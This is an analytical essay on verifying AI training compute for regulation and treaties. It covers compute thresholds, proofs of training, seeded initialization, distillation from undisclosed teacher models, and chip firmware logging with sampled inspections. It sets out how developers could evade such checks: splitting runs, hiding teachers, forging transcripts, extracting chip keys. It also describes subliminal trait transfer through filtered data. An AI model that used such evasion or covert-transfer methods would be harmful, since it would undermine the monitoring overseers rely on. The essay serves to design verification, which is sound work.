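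*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) takes up this second aim. Westover and Sheffield want to restrict the computing that companies use to improve AI capabilities, which requires a definition that companies cannot evade by relabeling their work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exempt some safety research and product development so that companies can put their remaining chips to good use. They would still rather count too much than too little, and they suggest dropping some exemptions if these prove too hard to apply.

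Their proposal includes the experiments, but it also requires judging why they were run. A proof can establish that a computation took 10²² FLOP, but not whether the researchers ran it to make a model safer or more capable, and the same ablation might serve both purposes. A Verifier who counted all compute, whatever its purpose, would need only the total.

### How poorly outsiders can infer the figure

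The Commission's guidelines describe training compute as "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". A provider knows how many chips it used and for how long. When a model reaches the threshold or is expected to, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the notification must give the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it. A regulator who doubted the estimate would have much less information than the provider.

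Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

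In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had published detailed estimates, explained what might have been wrong with them. Nesov had guessed that one generation of Claude Opus models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, reasoning partly from prices and likely profit margins. The new guess is about half as much hardware, after Nesov changed the assumptions about the number format, the share of the chips' peak speed that Anthropic achieves and the amount of training data per parameter. Outsiders can't observe any of these. Nesov also noted that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

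Other estimates have been just as loose. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, the low ends of these ranges imply about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the high ends about 4 × 10²⁶. California's threshold lies between the two, so even a careful outsider could not have told whether the model exceeded it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, described the same threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs, although Meta's published figure for Llama 3.1 is within a factor of three of the threshold.

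A regulator also cannot assume that each new flagship model took more compute to train than the last. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT models, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

Kaplan's statement also fits the evidence that final runs are a small part of a developer's computing. On H100 chips at $2 an hour and 30% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. Half of that bill would pay for more than twenty such runs. The comparison is rough because Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and may have trained larger models.

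If Kaplan's figures are right, most of the year's Claude models fall below the compute threshold in SB 53's definition of a frontier model. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether people outside the company can verify who is covered, which they mostly cannot do for training compute.

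### Why a fixed cap weakens every year

Even a perfectly enforced cap on FLOP would permit more capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours and DeepSeek 2.788 million, on slightly weaker chips. In FLOP the difference is about thirteenfold, and the EU's threshold falls in the middle: Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is well above 10²⁵, while DeepSeek-V3's official run is well below it. Five months separated the two releases. (The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on other criteria.)

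One pair of models may exaggerate the trend, since Meta could have chosen a design that needed less compute, so longer studies give a better idea of the rate. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Progress in language models appears to be much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many models and tests on a common scale to compare how much compute different models had needed for similar results, and estimated that compute efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

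If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a result that takes C FLOP today will take C / gᵗ after t years. The table applies both rates to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column gives the number of H100 chips that could finish the run in 90 days at 35% of peak speed, assuming the sixfold gain.

| Years later | FLOP needed, halving every 16 months | FLOP needed, sixfold yearly gain | H100s for 90 days, sixfold yearly gain |
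|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 37,000 |
| 1 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6,200 |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 170 |

Nobody knows whether a sixfold yearly gain will last three years, and the later rows are the least certain. But even one more year would put the run within reach of a far smaller cluster. After two years it would be at the lower edge of what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale computing, and a regime designed around their definition might miss it. Several participants in the LessWrong discussion concluded from Kaplan's statement that covert projects may need less hardware than plans for an international agreement have assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which could still be more than 10²⁶.

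Developers discover many of these savings through experiments that a proof of training leaves out. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rule that caps only final runs would let developers use any amount of compute to learn how to make the next run more efficient. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer who stayed within a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could, after about 15 months, match results that had previously taken 10²⁷ FLOP.

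Legislators could lower the cap on a schedule. To keep pace with a sixfold gain, they would have to divide it by six every year. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would then drop within three years to under five times the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a language model as general-purpose, and the rule would apply to many small developers.

A limit could instead be based on the model's performance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies set limits partly in terms of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. More efficient training lowers the loss, so this limit would not become less effective as training methods improve, as a FLOP cap does. Kaplan welcomed shared measures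 but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which does not reflect the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

Cryptography would suit such a limit fairly well, because a proof of a model's test score, like the one Liang and colleagues designed, does not need to cover the training. But the developer would still choose which models to commit to.

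## Earlier pretraining and distillation from undisclosed models

A proof of training can also leave out compute that directly shaped the finished model. A developer who trains a large model in secret can transfer its capabilities to a declared model by starting the declared run from the hidden model's weights or by using the hidden model's outputs as training data.

### Starting weights

The proof ties a run to the committed starting weights w₀, but w₀ can be anything. Shavit gives the extreme case of a Prover who presents an already trained model as a random initialization. A Prover could also report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. If a rule applied to runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into twenty equal parts, and a valid proof of the last part would cover only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

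Shavit's remedy is to require every run to start from weights produced by a publicly known pseudorandom generator, a fixed program that stretches a short seed into a long string that looks random. The Verifier runs the same program and compares the result with the starting weights w₀, or the Prover proves in zero knowledge that they match. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion starting points. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so there is practically no chance that one of those starting points is a trained model. Checking only that the starting weights look random would be weaker. Choi and colleagues note that statistical tests for this are loose enough for a cheat to exploit.

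The seed alone is not quite enough. A Prover who knows the starting weights before settling on the data can design batches that push the weights in a chosen direction, for example towards a hidden model. A short run with a valid proof might then end close to weights that took far more computing to find. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

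Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training documents, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the Prover picks. The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in any document changes them all. The Prover learns the starting weights only after fixing the data, so it cannot tailor the data to them. The Verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone. Changing r lets an honest developer repeat a run with a different random start.

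Choi and colleagues tested other parts of their scheme by forging transcripts. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved the weights every 1,000 steps. They relied mainly on a memorization test, which works because a model fits the text it has just trained on better than other text, and this advantage fades only gradually.

- To imitate a developer who hides a model's early training, they glued the first half of one run to the second half of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later model showed no memory of the data before it.
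- They then filled the gap with weighted averages of two saved models. The averages had not memorized the data that had supposedly produced them.
- They also added undeclared data to a single segment of a run. The memorization test missed this, but the segment showed an unusually large change in the weights, and re-running it gave a different result.

The new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, not counting any re-running. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection.

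A Verifier with a perfect proof of every step would not need these tests, because each step has to follow from the one before. It would still need the seed check, which Choi and colleagues support with an informal argument rather than an experiment. They reason that large networks have a vast number of equivalent solutions that lie far apart, so a Prover would have to try an infeasible number of seeds to find one that leads to a particular set of weights. They acknowledge exceptions, such as linear models, where every starting point leads to roughly the same result. Their seed also requires the data in advance, which rules out reinforcement learning, but a developer could prove the reinforcement learning as a continuation of a pretraining run that did start from a seed.

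### Models built on other models

Fine-tuning starts from a model that somebody has already trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* gives a way to prove that a model came from a "public initialization", so the Verifier knows which model the developer built on, but not how much compute went into training it. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/16,000 of what Meta reported for the original training. To get the total, the Verifier must either trust Meta's figure or obtain a proof of Meta's run.

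Every ancestor therefore needs its own proof, going back to a model initialized from a seed. Developers can't easily produce such a proof for a model they have already trained. They would need the original data and intermediate weights, and commitments made after the run would not show that the Prover had fixed its data in advance. A regime that began now would have to accept declared figures for existing models or forbid developers to build on them.

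The Verifier also cannot count on recognizing a known model that the developer started from. If a developer reorders the neurons in one layer and adjusts the neighboring layers to match, the network behaves exactly as before, but its weights have a different hash. A layer with b neurons allows b! such orderings. Choi and colleagues list hidden earlier training among the things a Verifier may want to detect, and they define the task so that a reordered copy still counts as the same model.

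### Training data that another model wrote

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The outputs are usually text, such as worked solutions to math problems. The student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the token alone. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. In each case the teacher has to process all of the text.

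Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student model on 1 trillion tokens that a teacher model generated. The teacher has 1 trillion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Computing | Calculation | FLOP | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10²³ | 0.2% |
| Writing the student's data | 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2.2% |
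| Training the teacher | 6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 9 × 10²⁵ | 97.6% |

A proof of the student's training covers about one five-hundredth of the total compute. Even if the student starts from a public seed and the developer commits to the data beforehand, the proof will not reveal the teacher, because a commitment to a document doesn't record who or what wrote it. A rule that counts the generation of synthetic data, as the EU's does, would raise the counted compute to only about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, unless it also counted the teacher's training.

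The second row is larger than the first because of the difference in size between the models. With 2 FLOP per parameter for writing a token and 6 for training on it, the ratio of writing to training is

2N(teacher) / 6N(student) = N(teacher) / 3N(student)

Generating the data therefore takes more compute than a single pass of training on it when the teacher is more than three times as large as the student. In the example, the teacher is about 11 times as large.

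Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the energy used by each stage of distillation. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model once on existing answers and once on answers that a 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote to the same questions. With the teacher's answers, the student's own training used 5.35 kilowatt-hours instead of 6.30, because it finished learning sooner. But generating the answers used another 10.6, so the whole process used 16.65 kilowatt-hours instead of 7. A proof of the student's training would have covered only the 5.35 kilowatt-hours. For a 13-billion-parameter student, generating the same answers accounted for only about a quarter of the energy. None of these figures includes the teacher's own training.

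In these experiments, the smallest student scored slightly higher when trained on the teacher's answers than on the existing ones, but the two larger students scored lower. Lambert and Luccioni find that distillation saves energy mainly when many students share one set of answers. Their students were small and already pretrained, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. Reusing a teacher also makes training compute harder to count. If ten students learn from one teacher, a limit on a developer's total compute should count the teacher's training once, while a limit on each model has to either count it in full for every student or divide it among them.

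### Whether the data reveal the teacher

Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that a Verifier cannot reliably detect a teacher model's influence by reading the training data. Under a zero-knowledge proof, the Verifier would not see the data, so any test for model-written text would have to run inside the proof or on a machine that both sides trust.

Alex Cloud and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl, although its fine-tuning data mentioned no animals.

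Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student shared a base model, and failed between models that started from different random weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and a student that imitates the teacher's numbers learns the same shift. That direction represents owls only in models that encode concepts similarly. When Blank and colleagues applied one model's shift to help it predict a different model's numbers, its predictions got worse.

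Later studies reach different conclusions about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the model. They found no effect when they trained all the weights, and little when they changed the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation. One student named the wolf, its teacher's preferred animal, in 50% of answers under the prompt it had trained with and 13% with no prompt, against 9% before training. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on. With about 26,000 number lists from a teacher that favored cats, the student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights were trained. The effect grew with more data, but training all the weights required far more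 data than training a small add-on. This matters here because a developer who distills a hidden model would probably use a lot of data.

A student model can pick up a teacher's trait without sharing its base model, but the transfer is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, data order, model size and architecture, and found some transfer in every case. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students favored the teacher's animal more than any student in the control group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and data order both differed, the share fell to 19% and the typical gain to less than one point.

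These experiments concern minor preferences, and a developer who wanted to pass on real ability would use readable solutions, not lists of numbers. For a Verifier, they mainly show that data can carry a teacher's influence even after a filter has removed every visible reference to it. Some tests can detect traits that a reader would miss. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) finds a teacher's traits in the changes to the student's weights, and reports that other researchers have recovered a trait from the data the teacher wrote. But learning that a teacher liked owls does not identify the teacher or show how many FLOP went into training it.

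Other methods try to identify the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the grammar of a student's answers with that of several candidate teachers. The method replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five, and looks for a candidate that is unusually close to the student. It was tested on twelve public models that other groups had made by further training students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and it picked R1 for all twelve. In a separate test on newly distilled students, it identified the teacher of 18 out of 19 in math and 15 out of 19 in conversation.

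The method can only identify a teacher from a list of candidates. When Jang and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list, the method correctly selected none of the others. A model distilled from an undisclosed teacher would produce the same result, and a model that never had a teacher might too. Jang and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify, and they warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use".

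### The dispute over Chinese models

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid using their models' outputs to train competitors, and Jang and colleagues note that both companies have reported attempts to collect outputs for this purpose. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

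Even perfect proofs of training would show only how many tokens a Chinese model trained on, not which of them came from an American model. The American companies may have better evidence in their records of what their models wrote for customers. A Chinese developer could use a non-membership proof to show that a particular answer is not in its committed dataset. But rewording the answer slightly would change its hash, so the proof would rule out only exact copies.

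Even if both sides agreed on the facts, they would have to decide which country's total should include the computing used to train the teacher. That training took place in American data centers. Counting it again for the Chinese student would inflate the worldwide total, but leaving it out would understate the computing that went into the student. A limit on each country's computing would probably leave it out of China's total, and inspectors could then account for every chip in China without finding the largest part of the computing behind a model.

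### Proofs for a whole ancestry

A developer could extend the proofs to all of a model's ancestors. Each ancestor would have a proof of training, and the oldest would start from a seed. For synthetic data, the developer would add proofs of inference to show that a committed teacher produced each document, and would prove that the student's dataset contains these same documents. The developer might then be able to fold all the proofs into one, as with the steps of a single run. In the worked example, the proved compute would rise from 1.8 × 10²³ to 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the full total.

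The combined proof would have to count the compute of shared ancestor models only once. Suppose a student has two teachers, both fine-tuned from a base model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting the base model once for each teacher gives 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold of 10²⁶, although the developer trained the base model only once.

If a developer discloses its teacher models, chained proofs would stop it from understating how much training they had, and a regulator would not have to rely on estimates. The chain could also show that a model's weights do not derive from an undeclared model, because it would trace them back to a public seed, which precedes all training.

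There is no such natural end for data. Some documents, such as web pages, licensed books or contractors' answers, have to come from outside, and no proof covers how they were produced. A Prover with a hidden teacher could declare the teacher's outputs as outside text. The same text gives identical files and hashes whether a person or a model wrote it, so the Verifier would again receive the same messages.

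A strict rule could allow only public text collections that predate the models in question. The Verifier would compare the commitment with its own copy of the collection. This rule would heavily burden honest developers, who could not use recent text, licensed material or human feedback.

Even then, a hidden model could influence the student by choosing which documents the student sees. Feng and colleagues describe a technique called logit-linear selection, which requires no new text. A model scores pairs of answers in an existing dataset by how much a biased instruction would shift its preference between them. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs, and a student trained on these can pick up the bias. It is unclear how much general ability selection alone could pass on, but developers already use models to filter pretraining data. If the trillion-parameter teacher from the example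 read 15 trillion tokens to choose the best trillion, it would use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifteen times as much as it needed to write a trillion tokens. To exclude this too, the rule would have to make developers train on the entire collection, including the low-quality documents.

A secret teacher of this size would still be hard to hide physically. Training it in 90 days would take about 33,000 H100 chips running at 35% of peak speed, so a Verifier has a better chance of finding the chips than of recognizing the text.

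## Chip-level logging combined with proofs of training

During a large training run, every chip involved holds part of the model in its memory. Shavit's 2023 design uses this to catch runs that a Prover doesn't declare. Each chip logs fingerprints of its memory at random moments, and the Prover must show which training run produced each one. Proofs about declared runs therefore provide evidence about hidden runs, which leave fingerprints that no declared run produced.

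### From a chip's memory to a training transcript

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards and put one on each chip. Every training update changes the shards, so a copy of a single shard records how far the run had got when the copy was made.

At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) briefly stops the chip, copies the shard to storage that the Prover controls, and computes a hash of it. The chip either keeps this hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. The moments have to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each snapshot.

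For each logged hash, the Prover must supply a matching training transcript, the kind of record that proof-of-learning uses. To protect its secrets, the Prover hands over only hashes of the transcript's contents. It must also keep transcripts of small runs, because the Verifier cannot tell from a shard alone whether the run was small or large.

The Verifier then checks the transcripts by re-running parts of them on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The Prover loads the real data and weights, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes. It then re-runs segments as in proof-of-learning and checks that the corresponding slice of the result is very close to the shard that the chip logged. The Verifier learns only whether the transcript passed. The cluster can also test whether the run followed the rules,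 for instance on total compute or the kind of data used.

Shavit chose re-running because zero-knowledge proofs were far too slow for long training runs. With the perfect proofs assumed here, the Prover could do this part of the verification on its own machines, without a trusted cluster.

Finally, inspectors examine a random sample of the Prover's chips. They can visit the data center, or the Prover can send the selected servers to a neutral site after removing sensitive parts such as storage drives. An inspector compares each chip's serial number with the one the Verifier asked for. A match also shows that the Prover has not secretly resold the chip. The inspector then reads the log and checks for signs of tampering with the logging.

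### What a hidden run leaves behind

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 1.16 million chip-days. In Shavit's examples, each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, the run would leave about 116,000 snapshots.

These snapshots can distinguish the one-run world from the two-run world. A Prover with a second run can still send the same proofs about the first, but its chips' logs will differ. If it claims that a snapshot from the hidden run belongs to the declared one, the re-run will not produce the logged shard. The two will not match by chance, because a shard has far more than 2 to the power of a million possible values, even with every weight rounded to a single bit. If the Prover instead supplies the hidden run's true transcript, it has declared that run. If it withholds the logs of the chips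 involved, an inspector may find the snapshots on a chip.

The scheme would also capture much of the computation that a proof about a finished model leaves out. Abandoned branches of a run leave snapshots, and so does training a secret teacher model, regardless of what happens to the text the teacher generates. Shavit suggests that the firmware could also log weights during inference, so that a chip running the teacher would hold weights that the Prover has to explain.

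A snapshot from early in a run is weaker evidence. Suppose the rules forbid runs above H FLOP. If a chip logs a snapshot before the run reaches H, the Prover can give the true transcript up to that moment and claim that the run stopped there. Only later snapshots prove a violation, and a run that barely exceeds H leaves very few of them. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, which leave many such snapshots in their second half.

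### Proof-of-training-transcript

The scheme fails if the Prover can invent a false transcript that leads to the logged weights. Shavit uses the name "proof-of-training-transcript" for a protocol that rules this out. It has two parts: a set of rules R that the Prover follows while training and reporting, and a procedure V with which the Verifier checks the result. The protocol must meet three conditions:

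- V accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- V takes at most time J.
- No method that takes less than time F can turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂.

"Substantially different" means the false transcript adds or removes at least a certain number of training examples, or changes the settings by at least a certain amount. A good protocol has a small J and a very large F, so checking a transcript takes little compute and forging one takes a great deal.

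This is harder than proof-of-learning, which researchers designed to settle who owns a model. The forger here is the developer, who has the complete true record of the run and only needs to alter it, whereas the forger in an ownership dispute is typically a thief who has the finished weights and perhaps the data, but not the record. A developer might also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run itself, for example doubling its costs to break a treaty unnoticed. Because the Verifier sees only one shard, the Prover might also try to invent the rest of the model around it. Shavit argues informally that this would not make forgery easier, because the invented layers would need a plausible training history of their own.

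Even a perfect proof of training falls short of the definition, because it shows only that some data and settings lead to the logged weights, not that the Prover used them. To fix this, the Prover can commit to its data and settings before training, and the chip's firmware can log the hash of that commitment. Since nobody yet knows which weights the chip will log, the Prover cannot design a false transcript that ends in them. Starting every run from a public seed also helps. Committing to the data in advance is hard in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during the run.

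Baker and colleagues also point out that the declared code can be deceptive. A program that supposedly computes updates might simply copy in weights that the Prover prepared earlier, and a re-run would give the same result. The Verifier therefore has to check that the code really does training. They list more than a dozen tests for false transcripts, such as whether the model improves at the expected rate, but say it is unclear which would be enough. The Verifier can keep some of its tests secret, so the Prover must commit to a transcript without knowing them, much as states do not know all the methods that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to detect nuclear activity.

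Nobody appears to have built a full proof-of-training-transcript. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and places this one among those that still need research and have no working prototype. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's tests for forged transcripts were a first step, but they are heuristics without a proven lower bound on the effort needed for forgery.

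Several systems from 2026 improve transcript checking but do not connect it to chip logs. In *OVIG*, the trainer follows a training path that is public from the start, saves the training state at intervals, and commits to the saved states after the run. Auditors then choose which intervals to replay. *SciCheck* also replays short segments, and it tests whether the outcome of the whole run looks like the product of genuine training. It cannot compare the outcome with a single correct result, because honest runs with different random starts end in different weights. This test may be enough for a scientific claim, but a Verifier looking for hidden runs needs to know that the transcript is the original one.

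The system by Liu and Sharma comes closest, because it records every update as it happens. But it depends on a program that the trainer installs, and the trainer could start another run without it. The main advantage of firmware logging is that the owner doesn't have to switch it on.

### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier does not have to examine every chip, only enough to find at least one from each large run. Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number:

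s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the probability of detection that the Verifier wants.
- H is the size in FLOP above which a run counts as large.
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips that the Prover owns.
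- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- Tₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days.

The run needs at least H / (aT) chips. Dividing this number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. Because snapshots are logged at random times, the chance that such a chip logged at least one during the period is 1 − e^(−fTₘ). Multiplying these two probabilities gives x, the chance that one inspection finds evidence. All s inspections miss with probability (1 − x)ˢ, which the equation sets equal to 1 − p. The last factor reduces the number of inspections needed for long runs, because the Verifier has several periods to catch them.

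Shavit applies the equation to several past and future models, assuming H100 chips, 30-day periods, 0.1 snapshots a day and a 90% chance of detection. One row is for a projected 280-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| H100-days | 115,000 |
| H100s needed to train it in a year | 314 |
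| Inspections a year if the Prover owns 1,000 chips | 7 |
| Inspections a year if it owns 100,000 | 771 |
| Inspections a year if it owns 10 million | 77,200 |

Now take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a Prover with 1 million H100s, and keep the other assumptions. If the run lasts 30 days, it needs 1.157 million chip-days / 30, or about 38,600 chips, which is 3.86% of the stock. The chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 0.0386 × 0.95, or 3.67%, and

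s ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0367) ≈ 61.7

The Verifier must inspect 62 chips a month. On average about 2.3 of them will hold evidence, and there is a 10% chance that none will. The number of inspections depends on the share of the Prover's capacity that the run takes up. Both the run and the stock are ten times larger than in Shavit's row, so the result is close to the 771 a year, or 63 a month, given there.

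| Change to the example | Inspections a month |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| 99% chance of detection | 124 |
| H set to 5 × 10²⁵, so that the guarantee starts at 10²⁶ | 125 |
| One snapshot every 100 days | 230 |
| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, or a stock of 10 million chips | 627 |
| Chips work at 35% of peak speed | 21 |

The last row shows that the equation is conservative. It assumes that the Prover runs every chip at full speed, but a real run would need about three times as many chips and would be easier to find.

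More frequent snapshots would hardly reduce the number of inspections, and they would slow training. Chips in a training run work in step, so stopping one can hold up all the others. With 38,600 chips and 0.1 snapshots a day, some chip stops every 22 seconds. If each stop held up the whole run for a second, the run would lose about 4.5% of its time. Taking one snapshot every 100 days would cut the loss to under half a percent but require nearly four times as many inspections. That might be a good trade, since Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%.

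A Prover gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is less likely to include one of those chips, but the Verifier has more periods in which to look. Shavit calculates that even making the run a hundred times longer would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the run leaves the same number of snapshots on more chips.

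Several Provers could make a training run harder to detect by splitting it among themselves. If ten companies each contribute a tenth of the chips, an inspection of any one company is much less likely to find evidence. The Verifier can counter this by treating all of them as a single Prover that owns every chip in the world. Shavit assumes a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a Verifier who wants a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. That takes roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

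The estimate makes the scheme look practical, but its assumptions may not last. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's total chip capacity, assumed here to equal 30 million H100s, and also rises as the runs of concern get smaller. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, catching runs that reach the same capability would take about 1,400 inspectors after one year and 8,400 after two. Shavit acknowledges the trend but expects runs near the frontier to remain easy to catch.

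The figure of 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, is also uncertain. That rate seems reasonable for reading serial numbers and logs, but looking for hidden changes to the circuits takes much longer. Baker and colleagues describe how a Verifier could strip chips layer by layer and scan them, but modern chips have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys the chip.

### What the chips must be able to do

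A log is useful only if the Prover cannot switch it off or falsify it. This depends on several features of the hardware.

With secure boot, a chip checks the digital signature on its firmware when it starts, and runs only firmware that an approved party has signed. That party is usually the chip's designer, who would have to sign only firmware that takes snapshots. The chip must also reject older signed versions that don't take them.

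Attestation lets the Verifier confirm remotely that a chip is running the right firmware. The chip holds a private key and uses it to sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running. A single statement shows only what is running at that moment, so a Prover could install the right firmware for a check and remove it afterwards. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest queries at random times, electricity meters, or a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without the right firmware.

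Confidential Computing runs an agreed program on encrypted data without letting the machine's owner see or alter the process. The scheme does not need it, but it would let the Verifier test the Prover's models without revealing the tests to the Prover or the models to the Verifier. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot program to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit.

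The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. The chip could log the compiled program and the memory region where the Prover says the weights are, so that the Verifier can check the claim later. A stricter rule would let chips run only programs that the Verifier has approved in advance. Baker and colleagues still consider identifying deliberately disguised weights an open problem.

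None of these features is enough by itself to stop an owner with physical access. A state can take a chip to a laboratory, measure its power use while it signs messages, and try to work out the private key. With the key, it can sign any log. The Verifier would then see valid signatures whether or not there was a hidden run. The two-worlds argument would apply again, because the logs would just be messages from the Prover.

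Shavit relies on physical inspection to prevent this. Most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if the manufacturer adds tamper-evident packaging. Even if the Prover forges the logs of all 38,600 chips in the example, an inspector can detect the tampering by noticing damage on one of them.

Cankaya, however, considers seals useful but doubts that they can give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, so wants cameras, sensors or guards around the hardware at all times. A state could secretly practice its attacks on copies of the equipment. It would still have to succeed every time, because a Prover who wants to look compliant must avoid being caught even once.

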